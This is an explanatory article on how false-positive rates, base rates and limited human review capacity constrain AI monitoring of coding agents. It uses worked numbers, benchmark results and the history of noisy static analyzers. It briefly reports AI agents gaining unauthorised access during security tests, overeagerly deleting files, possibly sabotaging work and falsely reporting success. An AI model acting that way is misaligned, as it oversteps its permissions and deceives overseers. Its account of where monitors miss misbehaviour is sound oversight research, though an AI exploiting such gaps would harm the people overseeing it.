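# Human review capacity and false alarms as limits on AI monitoring

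## How an AI monitor and its human reviewers work together

In AI monitoring, an automated system watches the work of AI agents, software developers or users and passes whatever looks suspicious to a person. This system, called the monitor, is now usually an AI model itself, because agents and users produce far more text than people could read. A small number of human reviewers make the final judgement, so what they and the monitor catch depends on the monitor's accuracy, how many cases the reviewers can examine, and how they respond when most of those cases turn out to be harmless.

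Developers of advanced AI now monitor the AI agents they use internally. They give these agents more and more work, including safety research and the training of new models, and an agent with aims its developer never intended could use its access for sabotage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how this monitoring usually works. AI models read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

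### A queue of coding sessions

An imaginary software company has coding agents that complete 100,000 sessions a week. A coding agent is an AI model that does programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. A session is the full record of one task (researchers also say "transcript" or "trajectory"). When a session ends, a monitor reads the record and scores it from 1 to 10 for how serious any misbehaviour looks. Every session that scores at or above the threshold of 7 becomes an alert and enters a queue.

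Three reviewers work through the queue. For each alert, they read the session, decide whether the agent did something wrong, and choose a response. They may do nothing, make a repair, tighten the agent's permissions or investigate more widely. Long sessions take time to read properly, and together the reviewers can read 200 a week, which is their review budget. A fixed budget of human audits became a standard assumption in evaluations of AI oversight in 2023 and 2024.

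Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a real version in its *Risk Report: February 2026*. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising Claude model checked at least a tenth of their coding agents' file edits and shell commands, reading the earlier actions in the session each time. It produced about 10,000 positives a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, a summarising tool condensed what remained, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one for every 500 positives. A series of checks like this, in which each stage examines only what the previous one flagged, is called a cascade.

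A monitor that scores sessions, rather than labelling each one safe or dangerous, lets whoever runs it choose the threshold for review. With labels, the monitor's maker chooses it. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models and builds monitors, gives this as a reason to prefer scores. In the example, raising the threshold to 8 shortens the queue but lets more misbehaviour through, and lowering it to 6 does the reverse. Reviewers can also skip the threshold and take a fixed number of the highest-scoring sessions, such as 50, which keeps the queue the same length while the cut-off score varies.

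The effect of a threshold of 7, though, depends on which model produces the scores. Apollo Research had several models score the same session, in which an agent told to fix a bug and write tests had also run a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the session a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7. Apollo's more elaborate grading procedure gave it an 8, but that procedure also relies on AI models, so its score is not definitive. Of these four models, only GPT-5.5 would send the session to a human reviewer at a threshold of 7. A company that switches monitor models but keeps the old threshold changes which sessions its reviewers see, perhaps without noticing.

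In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) treat the threshold as the way to keep a monitor's false alarms within the number that people can review. With some monitors, though, changing the threshold can only reduce false alarms so far. One monitor they built gave its maximum score to about a quarter of harmless sessions in one set of tests, so no threshold could bring its false alarms below that level without switching the monitor off.

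### After the fact, before the action, or in a comment to the author

The imaginary company reviews actions after they happen. GovAI calls this "offline" review, and engineers also call it "asynchronous". Google DeepMind (2026) built an internal prototype that reviews coding-agent sessions this way and escalates findings to people. By June 2026 it had analysed about a million tasks, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). The agents never have to wait for review, and the monitor can read the whole session. But the action has already happened by then, and a data theft can't be undone. Google DeepMind therefore argues for real-time blocking of major cyberattacks and other particularly high-risk actions.

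Requiring a person to approve an action before it runs gives them a chance to prevent harm. At Anthropic, the coding tool usually asks the user to approve any shell command that is not on their list of allowed commands. However, the user sees only one step of an unfinished job, and every request interrupts other work. Most users had set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Anthropic judged the remaining human checks weak, even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request.

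A monitor can also block an action automatically, before a person reviews it. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It describes a classifier the company built to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the person checks only afterwards, a false alarm stops the task as well as taking up some of a reviewer's time.

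A monitor can also send its findings to whoever wrote the work. Google's code-analysis platform, Tricorder, posts them as comments on a proposed code change, where both the author and the colleague who must approve the change can see them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, with figures from January 2018, explains that either person can press "Not useful" on a finding, while the colleague can also press "Please fix" and typically approves the change only after the author has dealt with every comment. Anthropic uses a Claude model at a similar point in its process to check proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does.

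Comments of this kind don't create a central queue, but they still take up review time, in small amounts spread across many people's working days. The arrangement suits honest mistakes better than sabotage, because an author who planted a flaw on purpose has no reason to act on a comment about it. In that case, the safeguard is the colleague who approves the work.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose 10 of the imaginary company's 100,000 sessions are bad, and the monitor flags 9 of them along with 1,000 harmless ones.

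| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. It depends on what the company counts as bad. Fortune reported that most of the events Google DeepMind's monitors flagged did not come from adversarial intent, but more often from an agent's "misinterpretation or overeagerness". If an overeager agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, flagging the deletion is a false alarm for a company looking only for sabotage, but a correct detection for one that also wants to protect its files from mistakes.

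Recall is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 1,000 of 99,990, or 1%. Each is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither has to change if bad sessions become rarer.

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. In the "Alert" column, that is 9 of 1,009, or a little under 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are wrong, here just over 99%. Because the column includes both bad and harmless sessions, both figures change with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same.

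In an experiment with human auditors, raising the alert threshold reduced false alarms but also reduced the amount of sabotage caught. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people examined 55 sabotaged and 49 harmless research assignments and estimated the likelihood of sabotage in each. With an alert threshold of 30%, they flagged 45 of the sabotaged assignments and 36 of the harmless ones. At 50%, they flagged 30 and 17, and at 70%, they flagged 12 and 10. None of these thresholds combined high recall with few false alarms.

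At the 50% setting, 30 of 47 alerts (64%) were correct, but more than half of the assignments in the experiment were sabotaged. If only 1% were sabotaged, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, 10,000 assignments would produce about 55 correct alerts and 3,435 wrong ones, a precision of 1.6%. This assumes that auditors who knew sabotage was rare would judge as they did in the experiment, and they might not. Pramod and colleagues make the general point that benchmark designers set the share of bad cases far above anything in real use, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in practice.

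None of these measures accounts for the human reviewers. The overall catch rate includes them, because it is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags and a person then reviews and correctly recognises. It can be well below the monitor's recall. In Anthropic's test, its supervisor flagged 91% of 187 artificial sessions containing subtle attacks. The company did not test the next filter on those sessions, and GovAI objects that outsiders therefore cannot tell how many would have reached a person.

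Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss the alerts they receive. During 2026, Anthropic also used monitors to look for faults in training environments, the artificial tasks on which its models practise. Reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These dismissals did not lower the monitor's recall, because it had already flagged the environments.

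### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

In the same week, the monitor in the table flags 1% of harmless activity, and 99% of its alerts are wrong. These figures are easy to confuse because some engineers use "false positive rate" for the first and others use it for the second.

When people who write static-analysis tools, which inspect source code without running it, speak of "20% false positives", they usually mean that a fifth of the tool's reports are wrong. This is a false discovery rate. Google uses the same kind of measure for checks that appear during code review, which must produce less than 10% "effective false positives". *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* counts a report as an effective false positive if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the report is accurate but they didn't understand it. A mistaken report does not count if it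 leads someone to tidy up the code anyway.

Designers of AI monitors usually calculate the false positive rate as a share of harmless cases, so a rate of 1% means that the monitor flags one harmless case in a hundred. Pramod and colleagues use the same definition when they compare monitors at a limit of 10% of harmless sessions.

The two 10% limits allow very different numbers of false alarms at the imaginary company. The monitor designers' limit is a 10% false positive rate, so the monitor may flag up to 9,999 harmless sessions a week. If the limit is instead one wrong report in ten, a monitor that finds the same 9 bad sessions may flag only one harmless session. This second limit is ten thousand times stricter, since it amounts to a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

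People usually judge bug-finding tools by the share of reports that are false alarms, because developers see only the reports and lose patience when too many are worthless. It is also hard to define a "harmless case" in a large body of code, since it could be a line, a function, or every place where a bug might have been. Monitor designers have a natural unit, the session, so they can measure the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. They can also set a threshold from scores on harmless sessions alone, as Pramod and colleagues do, without knowing how common misuse will be. But this percentage does not tell reviewers what mix of harmless and harmful sessions to expect in their queue.

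A paper's subject also doesn't show which meaning of "false-positive rate" it uses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, and its "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's flags that a panel judged clearly false. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a more structured prompt for machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9. Its total flags fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69, because the new prompt also suppressed many flags of a kind that is rarely wrong. The "false-positive rate" therefore rose from 9% to 13%, even though the system raised fewer false alarms about the same papers.

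## How rare events and a fixed review budget limit detection

A monitor that flags 90% of bad sessions and only 1% of harmless ones can still be wrong in 99% of its alerts if bad sessions are rare enough, as they were at the imaginary company. Two formulas give the precision (the share of alerts that are correct) to expect at any base rate, and the number of false alarms that reviewers have time to check.

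### Precision and the budget condition

Suppose a company runs N sessions a week, and a share π of them (the base rate) is bad. Of the πN bad sessions, a monitor with recall r flags πrN. Of the (1 − π)N harmless sessions, a monitor with a false positive rate of f flags (1 − π)fN. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If the reviewers can examine B sessions a week, they can keep up only while there are no more than B alerts:

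N[πr + (1 − π)f] ≤ B

When the review budget is fixed, the acceptable false positive rate depends on the number of events monitored. A company that grows tenfold and keeps the same reviewers needs a false positive rate about ten times lower to stay within budget. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows this effect in a simulated corporate network. One detection method found 62% of attacks within a budget of ten false alarms a day, but 32% after the simulated staff and traffic grew tenfold.

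The ratio of correct to false alerts is (π / (1 − π)) × (r / f). The first factor depends only on how common bad cases are, and the second only on the monitor. So the monitor with the higher r / f has the higher precision at every base rate, but a company can't learn from a benchmark alone what that precision will be. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools that check citations, gives figures for realistic base rates. If 2% of references were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. These two numbers imply that GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each correct flag at base rates of 1% to 2%.

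### A million sessions, ten of them bad

The imaginary company has now grown to 1,000,000 sessions a week. Ten are still bad, so the base rate is 0.001%, and the reviewers can read 1,000 sessions. The monitor still has 90% recall, so it flags nine of the ten. When there are more alerts than the reviewers can read, they pick at random.

| False positive rate | Alerts a week | Precision | Share of alerts reviewed | Bad sessions reviewed |
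|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.09% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 99% | 8.9 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 100% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 100% | 9 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 90% | 100% | 9 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the reviewers can read only a random tenth of the alerts, and they find about one bad session a week. At 0.1%, the number of alerts roughly matches the review budget, so the reviewers see nearly all nine flagged bad sessions, along with 1,000 harmless ones. A precision of 90% allows only one false alert alongside the nine correct ones, which requires a false positive rate of about one in a million.

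In this example, the false positive rate needed for high precision is a thousand times lower than the rate needed to stay within the review budget. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% lets reviewers see eight more bad sessions a week. Lowering it further adds almost none, but it frees reviewers' time and leaves them with far fewer false alarms for each real one.

### The overall catch rate

The company's overall catch rate is the product of three factors:

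overall catch rate = recall × share of alerts reviewed × chance that the reviewer recognises a bad session

In the sabotage experiment described earlier, auditors recognised 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments at the middle setting. Suppose the company's reviewers recognise half of the bad sessions they read.

| Situation | Recall | Alerts reviewed | Recognised | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
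| False positive rate of 1% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Perfect recall | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Twice as many reviewers | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Reviewers who miss nothing | 90% | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| Same reviewers, reading twice as fast and recognising half as much | 90% | 20% | 25% | 4.5% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate of 0.1%, with lower recall | 60% | 99% | 50% | 30% |

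In the first situation, the company catches about one bad session every two weeks. Perfect recall would hardly help, because most flagged sessions would still go unread. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% multiplies the catch rate by ten. Even if the stricter threshold lowers recall by a third, the company catches more than six times as many bad sessions.

The second factor assumes that reviewers pick flagged sessions at random. Reviewers who start with the highest scores can do better, and detection then depends on the share of flagged bad sessions they reach. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared two ways of ranking agent runs to find those where the agent wrongly reported success. The top 10% of runs contained 72% of these failures when ranked by a simple text classifier, but only 13% when ranked by the strongest AI judge. Random picks would have found 10%. Half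 of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that around 7% of all runs were failures. That made them far easier to find than ten bad sessions in a million.

### What counts as one case

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per action or per session. Suppose a monitor checks every action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, a harmless session of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of raising at least one false alarm. At the company, that would be about 95,000 sessions a week, compared with 1,000 if the 0.1% rate applied to whole sessions. Bringing the rate per session back to 0.1% would require a rate per action of about 0.001%.

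The errors probably aren't independent. A monitor that wrongly flags one action because of an odd file name may well flag the next ten actions on the same file. The same number of false alarms then falls in fewer sessions, so 9.5% is close to the worst case. This reduces the reviewer's work only if they receive one alert per session rather than one per action.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) considers an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day and uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of network packets. This would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. That number is absurd because it treats each flagged packet as a separate alert. No security team would review the packets of one connection separately, and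 Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when the unit is a session. Still, a false alarm rate that sounds low can produce a large number of false alarms when the detector checks enough packets.

### Setting the threshold on harmless sessions

A company can set a threshold using only harmless sessions. It scores a sample of them and chooses the score that only the permitted share reaches. If that share is 0.1%, one sampled session in a thousand reaches the threshold.

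Checking that a monitor meets a low limit on false positives requires a large sample of harmless sessions. For one type of attack, Pramod and colleagues had 58 harmless sessions for setting thresholds and 525 for checking them, which is workable for a limit of 10%. But a monitor that flags none of 525 harmless sessions could still have a false positive rate of almost 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would produce about 5,700 alerts in the company's week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million harmless sessions with no alerts.

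Even thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate did not produce exactly that rate. Over 500 random splits of the harmless sessions, the false alarm rate on the held-out sessions averaged almost 11%. In one split, the rates for individual monitors ranged from 1.3% to 13%.

Harmless activity also changes after a company sets its threshold. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the classifier kept ranking malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but its false positive rate was 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The same drift at the imaginary company would give its reviewers 3,500 or 6,200 alerts a week, when they can read only 1,000.

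### Benchmark scores and fixed budgets

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor labels correctly, is close to useless for rare events. A monitor that never raises an alert labels 999,990 of the company's million sessions correctly, so it is 99.999% accurate. The monitor that flags nine of the ten bad sessions at a false positive rate of 0.1% is only 99.9% accurate. Erbacher objects that accuracy gives ignoring a harmless packet the same weight as catching an attack, although ignoring a harmless packet is worth nothing to the defender.

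F1, another common score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so like precision it depends on the base rate. On a benchmark with equal numbers of bad and harmless sessions, two monitors with 90% recall and false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% have nearly the same F1 scores, 0.94 and 0.95. At the company's base rate, their scores would be 0.002 and 0.018, and the first monitor would produce ten times as many alerts as the second.

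Some benchmarks report precision for an assumed base rate, but that rate can be unrealistically high. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, the best monitor has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. The paper calculates a precision of 60% "at realistic base rates", using the 8.1% share of rogue cases in its own test set. If ten in a million weekly sessions were bad, the same monitor would produce about 56,000 alerts a week, of which roughly one in 5,900 would be correct.

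*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict harmful behaviour before it happens. It assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious, and sets targets of at least 75% recall and 70% precision. No model met both targets. At 75% recall, the precision target allows a false positive rate of up to about 2.8%, which would still produce 28,000 false alarms a week at the company.

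Pramod and colleagues report recall with the monitor limited to flagging 10% of harmless sessions, rather than F1. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, mostly written by an AI model. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one by one. Others contain prompt injections, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The benchmark also records whether the monitor's first alert comes in time, meaning after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it has carried out the attacker's goal.

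These results are for four monitors that all run on Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The recall and timing figures can come from different thresholds, since each figure uses the best threshold available within the limit.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: recall | Decomposition: in time | Injection: recall | Injection: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
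| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations that another model call has extracted | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Most of the alerts outside the time window came too early, often while the agent was drafting or searching for something it would later misuse. The timing figures for decomposition attacks are also optimistic. They fall by about 12 percentage points on average when the threshold comes from separate harmless sessions, although recall hardly changes.

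Recall of 94% or more was measured at a very loose limit, which allows 10% of harmless sessions to be flagged. At the company, that would mean 100,000 false alarms a week. Reviewers could read 1% of the alerts, chosen at random, and would open one of the bad sessions about every eleven weeks. A better model doesn't change this much, because recall is already close to 100%. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging actions in the same way, reached 96% on decomposition attacks and 97% on injections at the same limit.

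Sessions in which the agent refuses a harmful request also use up the review budget. The benchmark counts them as harmless because the agent does nothing wrong. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions, at thresholds that would flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless sessions. A company whose agents often refuse would get more alerts than it expected from its calibration sample.

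### When too many sessions share the top score

Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had a usable threshold when reviewers could examine up to 10% of sessions. At the 2% limit used in earlier research on AI oversight, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma had no usable threshold.

The cause is tied scores, as with the monitor mentioned earlier that gave its top score to a quarter of harmless sessions. If a share φ of harmless sessions ties at the top score, no threshold can produce a false positive rate between zero and φ. In the injection tests, the monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation gave 63% of harmless sessions the maximum score of 10. Each of those sessions contained an injected instruction that the agent had ignored, and the monitor reacted to the instruction.

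Coarse scores cause a similar problem lower down the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave a single whole number each time, flagged about 14% of harmless sessions at a threshold of 9 and none at 10. Keeping false alarms under 10% therefore required a threshold of 10, where its recall on decomposition attacks dropped to 55%. For the models they ran themselves, the researchers averaged five scores per message, which allows finer steps but can't separate sessions that get a 10 every time.

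Reviewers can still read a random selection of the tied sessions. But if 1% of the company's harmless sessions tie at the top, the result is the same as in the first row of the table, where reviewers read a tenth of 10,000 alerts and find about one bad session.

### How long an alert waits

The budget condition compares weekly totals and does not account for timing. Suppose one reviewer takes ten minutes per alert on average, so can handle six an hour. In the standard model, the time between alerts and the length of each review vary at random, both following exponential distributions. If λ alerts arrive each hour on average and the reviewer can complete μ, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

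At five alerts an hour, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (6 − 5), or one hour, of which ten minutes is reading. At 5.7 an hour, it is 1 / 0.3, or three hours and 20 minutes, so a 14% increase in alerts more than triples the delay. At six an hour, the average load equals the reviewer's capacity, and the queue has no stable length. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean times at five and 5.7 alerts an hour would fall to 35 minutes and an hour and 45 minutes.

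At this speed, the imaginary company's 1,000 weekly reviews take 167 hours, the work of slightly more than four full-time people with no other duties. Sharing one queue shortens the wait, because each alert goes to whoever is free first, but the backlog still grows if 1,009 alerts arrive each week and only 1,000 can be reviewed. A company that wants prompt answers has to plan for fewer alerts than its reviewers could read in theory, so it needs a false positive rate some way below 0.1%. Prompt review matters most when an agent is waiting for approval or when early action could still limit the damage.

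A team with too many alerts can let them wait or leave some unread. Canale tested the equivalent choice for detection software that receives events faster than it can process them. Queuing the events lost no attacks but delayed detection by hours. Dropping events at random lost attacks in proportion to the share of events dropped. Dropping only the least informative logs, 14% of all events, left recall unchanged.

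### Axelsson's argument and the answers to it

Axelsson (1999) brought the base-rate argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how well a system for detecting break-ins can work. The base-rate fallacy, a term from psychology, is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it.

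In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, August 2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them bad. If a detector caught every bad event and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of bad events would reduce that share only to 58%. If it caught every bad event but falsely flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms would be real. At that point, in Axelsson's words, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Several detectors of the time had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the target of 1 in 100,000, though a few came close.

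Axelsson's limit is about trust more than capacity. The single security officer in the example might have time to check every alarm but would still learn to ignore them. Axelsson estimated that this happens when about half of alarms are false, based on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. Axelsson also called the base rate subjective and the ten-record event a simplification, and wrote that it was unproven either way whether detectors could meet the standard.

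One answer was to change the response to signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between investigating every signal, which costs too much, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector pointless.

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) searched 370 million emails at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for targeted messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten such attacks at the start, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have meant 370,000 false alarms. The researchers ranked emails by how suspicious they were on several measures at once, and raised an average of fewer than ten alerts a day. According to Ho's conference slides (2017), the method found 17 of 19 attacks, two of them previously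 unknown. With the same number of alerts, the best standard method found 4, and it needed at least 91 alerts a day to find 17.

Ten alerts a day over almost four years is about 14,000, so roughly one in 800 was correct. This is far below the 2% that Axelsson thought hopeless. The detector was still workable because an analyst could review a month of alerts in under 15 minutes, or a few seconds each. At three seconds per alert, the imaginary company's reviewers could check 200,000 a week, and a false positive rate of 1% would be manageable, but few agent sessions are that easy to judge. The study also tested the detector on past email, so it doesn't show whether analysts would stay attentive through years of almost nothing but false alarms.

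Detectors improved only slowly. Erbacher estimates that the best false alarm rates fell about tenfold in the two decades after Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data grew by more. This estimate is uncertain because researchers used "false alarm rate" for at least five different formulas. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that Axelsson's constraint still holds, and cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

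The most favourable recent result comes from Canale's simulation, where a method that combined weak signals about connected people, devices and programs found 71% of attacks within a review budget of ten. Rules that matched single events found 73%, but with 4,640 false alarms a day, and they found none within that budget. However, the simulated network recorded everything the combined method needed, and Canale had tuned that method's rules on some of the attack types. Its overall recall was 30% on attack types written after the tuning, against 97% on the earlier ones. On a real log of network logins, which lacked most of the information the method needed, Canale's methods detected the activity of a team of authorised attackers within budget only once.

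## Why developers ignored or abandoned noisy code checkers

Axelsson had to estimate from other industries how many false alarms people tolerate. Software companies later gained more direct experience by giving bug-finding tools to programmers who were free to ignore them, and many did. Most of the evidence on why programmers ignored them comes from companies describing their own tools. These companies blame false alarms, but also reports that were confusing, unimportant or badly timed.

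### Why code checkers raise false alarms

A static analyzer looks for places where source code breaks a programming rule. For example, a program that locks shared data must later unlock it. The analyzer finds each lock, follows the paths the program could take from there, and reports any path that never reaches an unlock.

Some of those paths can never happen. Suppose a function gives a variable a value only if condition A holds, and later uses the variable only if condition B holds. The program may crash if B can be true without A, but otherwise the code is fine. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues (2008), in *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs*, point out that no method can determine this for every program. The analyzer's designers must therefore choose between reporting doubtful paths, which produces false alarms, and skipping them, which misses bugs. Designers who want to miss as few bugs as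 possible often assume that every path can happen, according to *ZeroFalse* (2025), which uses AI models to filter the resulting warnings.

*Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of warnings that developers had switched off, reports estimates that 18% to 86% of warnings are false, depending on the tool. But many designers never measure this. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 analyzers that look for security flaws. Only 43 papers reported precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and 9 reported the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, while 182 reported how many vulnerabilities a tool found.

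### Coverity's customers and the true bugs they called false

In 2002, Coverity began selling a static analyzer that its founders had developed as university researchers, and by December 2009 it had about 700 customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that false alarms easily caused problems once they exceeded 30% of reports. Customers ignored the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and when it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose fewer false alarms. These numbers are rules of thumb from one company's dealings with its customers. Coverity also had a commercial reason to prefer fewer false alarms, since customers see the false reports but rarely learn of bugs the tool missed.

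The first few reports mattered most. Coverity sold its product through trials, in which an engineer ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code and presented the results within hours. If roughly the first three reports were false, people tended to dismiss the tool. If errors are independent, the first three reports will all be false less than 1% of the time when 20% of reports are false, and 12.5% of the time when half are. At the imaginary company, where 99% of alerts are wrong, a new reviewer's first three alerts would all be false 97% of the time.

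Customers also rejected reports that were correct. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Another, shown a loop whose body could never run, replied that a loop always runs at least once. Few mistakes were this bad, but people who didn't understand a report usually labelled it false instead of looking into it. After doing this once, they did it more readily. As they trusted the checker less, they rejected more of its complicated reports, which lowered their trust further.

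Developers can make a fairly accurate tool look bad by mistaking true reports for false ones. If 20% of reports are false and developers also reject a quarter of the true ones, they will consider 40% of all reports false, well above the level at which Coverity saw problems.

Coverity's engineers at first expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but they gave up that hope because of this cycle. They also gave up some checks that worked. For many years the product did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were not especially hard to find, but they were hard to explain to users, who had to repeat the analyzer's reasoning in their heads. The company instead used its most sophisticated analysis to remove false reports, because users did not have to understand reports they never saw.

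Finding more bugs could annoy customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that Coverity's tool had found. It then installed a new version, which found 3,600. The manager was furious that the team's progress seemed to have vanished and that the old version had missed so much. Some customers stopped upgrading. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% with each release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

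### Three failed attempts at Google

FindBugs is a free static analyzer for Java created by William Pugh and David Hovemeyer. Between 2006 and 2011, a small Google team worked with Pugh on three ways to get the company's engineers to use it.

In 2006, a team at Google ran FindBugs every night over all of the company's Java code and listed the results on a web dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard, which was not part of their normal work and mixed new warnings with old ones. Ayewah and colleagues, two of whom ran the project at Google, found that warnings about code that had since changed discouraged developers more than false positives did.

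The same two engineers then spent half their time for six months reading warnings themselves and filing the important ones, more than 1,000, as bug reports. Developers fixed over 700 of the reported bugs, according to *Deploying Enterprise-Wide Program Analysis Tools* (2009), a talk by one of the two engineers, John Penix. But the work took much longer than planned. The team had expected to read 1,500 warnings at five minutes each, or 125 hours. It read 5,000 at about eight minutes each, which took 650 hours, and about 55% of the warnings were false positives.

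In May 2009, Google asked engineers across the company to spend a week on FindBugs warnings. Hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of the reviewed warnings but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* concludes that many of the warnings were about real bugs that were not worth fixing, and that sorting warnings by hand could not keep up at a company of Google's size.

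The team's last attempt was to show FindBugs warnings as comments on proposed code changes. In 2008, Ayewah and colleagues described this as a success that scaled well, with more than 200 users confirming or suppressing thousands of warnings in six months. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its code-review tool, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* counts the attempt as a failure. Developers found too many of the comments useless and lost confidence in the tool. They could also set their own filters, so members of one team saw different warnings about the same code. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

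### What counts as a false alarm

Estimates of the share of FindBugs warnings that are false vary widely by source. FindBugs' website put the share below 50%, and Penix recorded about 55% at Google. But when Ayewah and colleagues examined 379 of the more serious warnings about Sun's Java Development Kit, they traced only 5 to a mistake in FindBugs' analysis. Another 160 were accurate but concerned code that never ran or problems with little or no effect. The remaining 214 seemed to affect what the program did, 38 of them substantially.

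About 1% of these warnings were false by the tool maker's standard, but a developer who also counts warnings that don't matter would put the figure at 44%. Penix's slides equate "I don't care" with "false positive" from the developer's point of view.

Google later adopted the developer's standard by counting effective false positives, the reports that lead to no useful action. It set different limits for different places:

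| Where the report appears | Effective false positives allowed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the compiler, where it stops the build | None | Easy to understand and fix; about correctness, not style |
| In code review, where the author may ignore it | Under 10% | Easy to understand and fix; could make a real difference to code quality |

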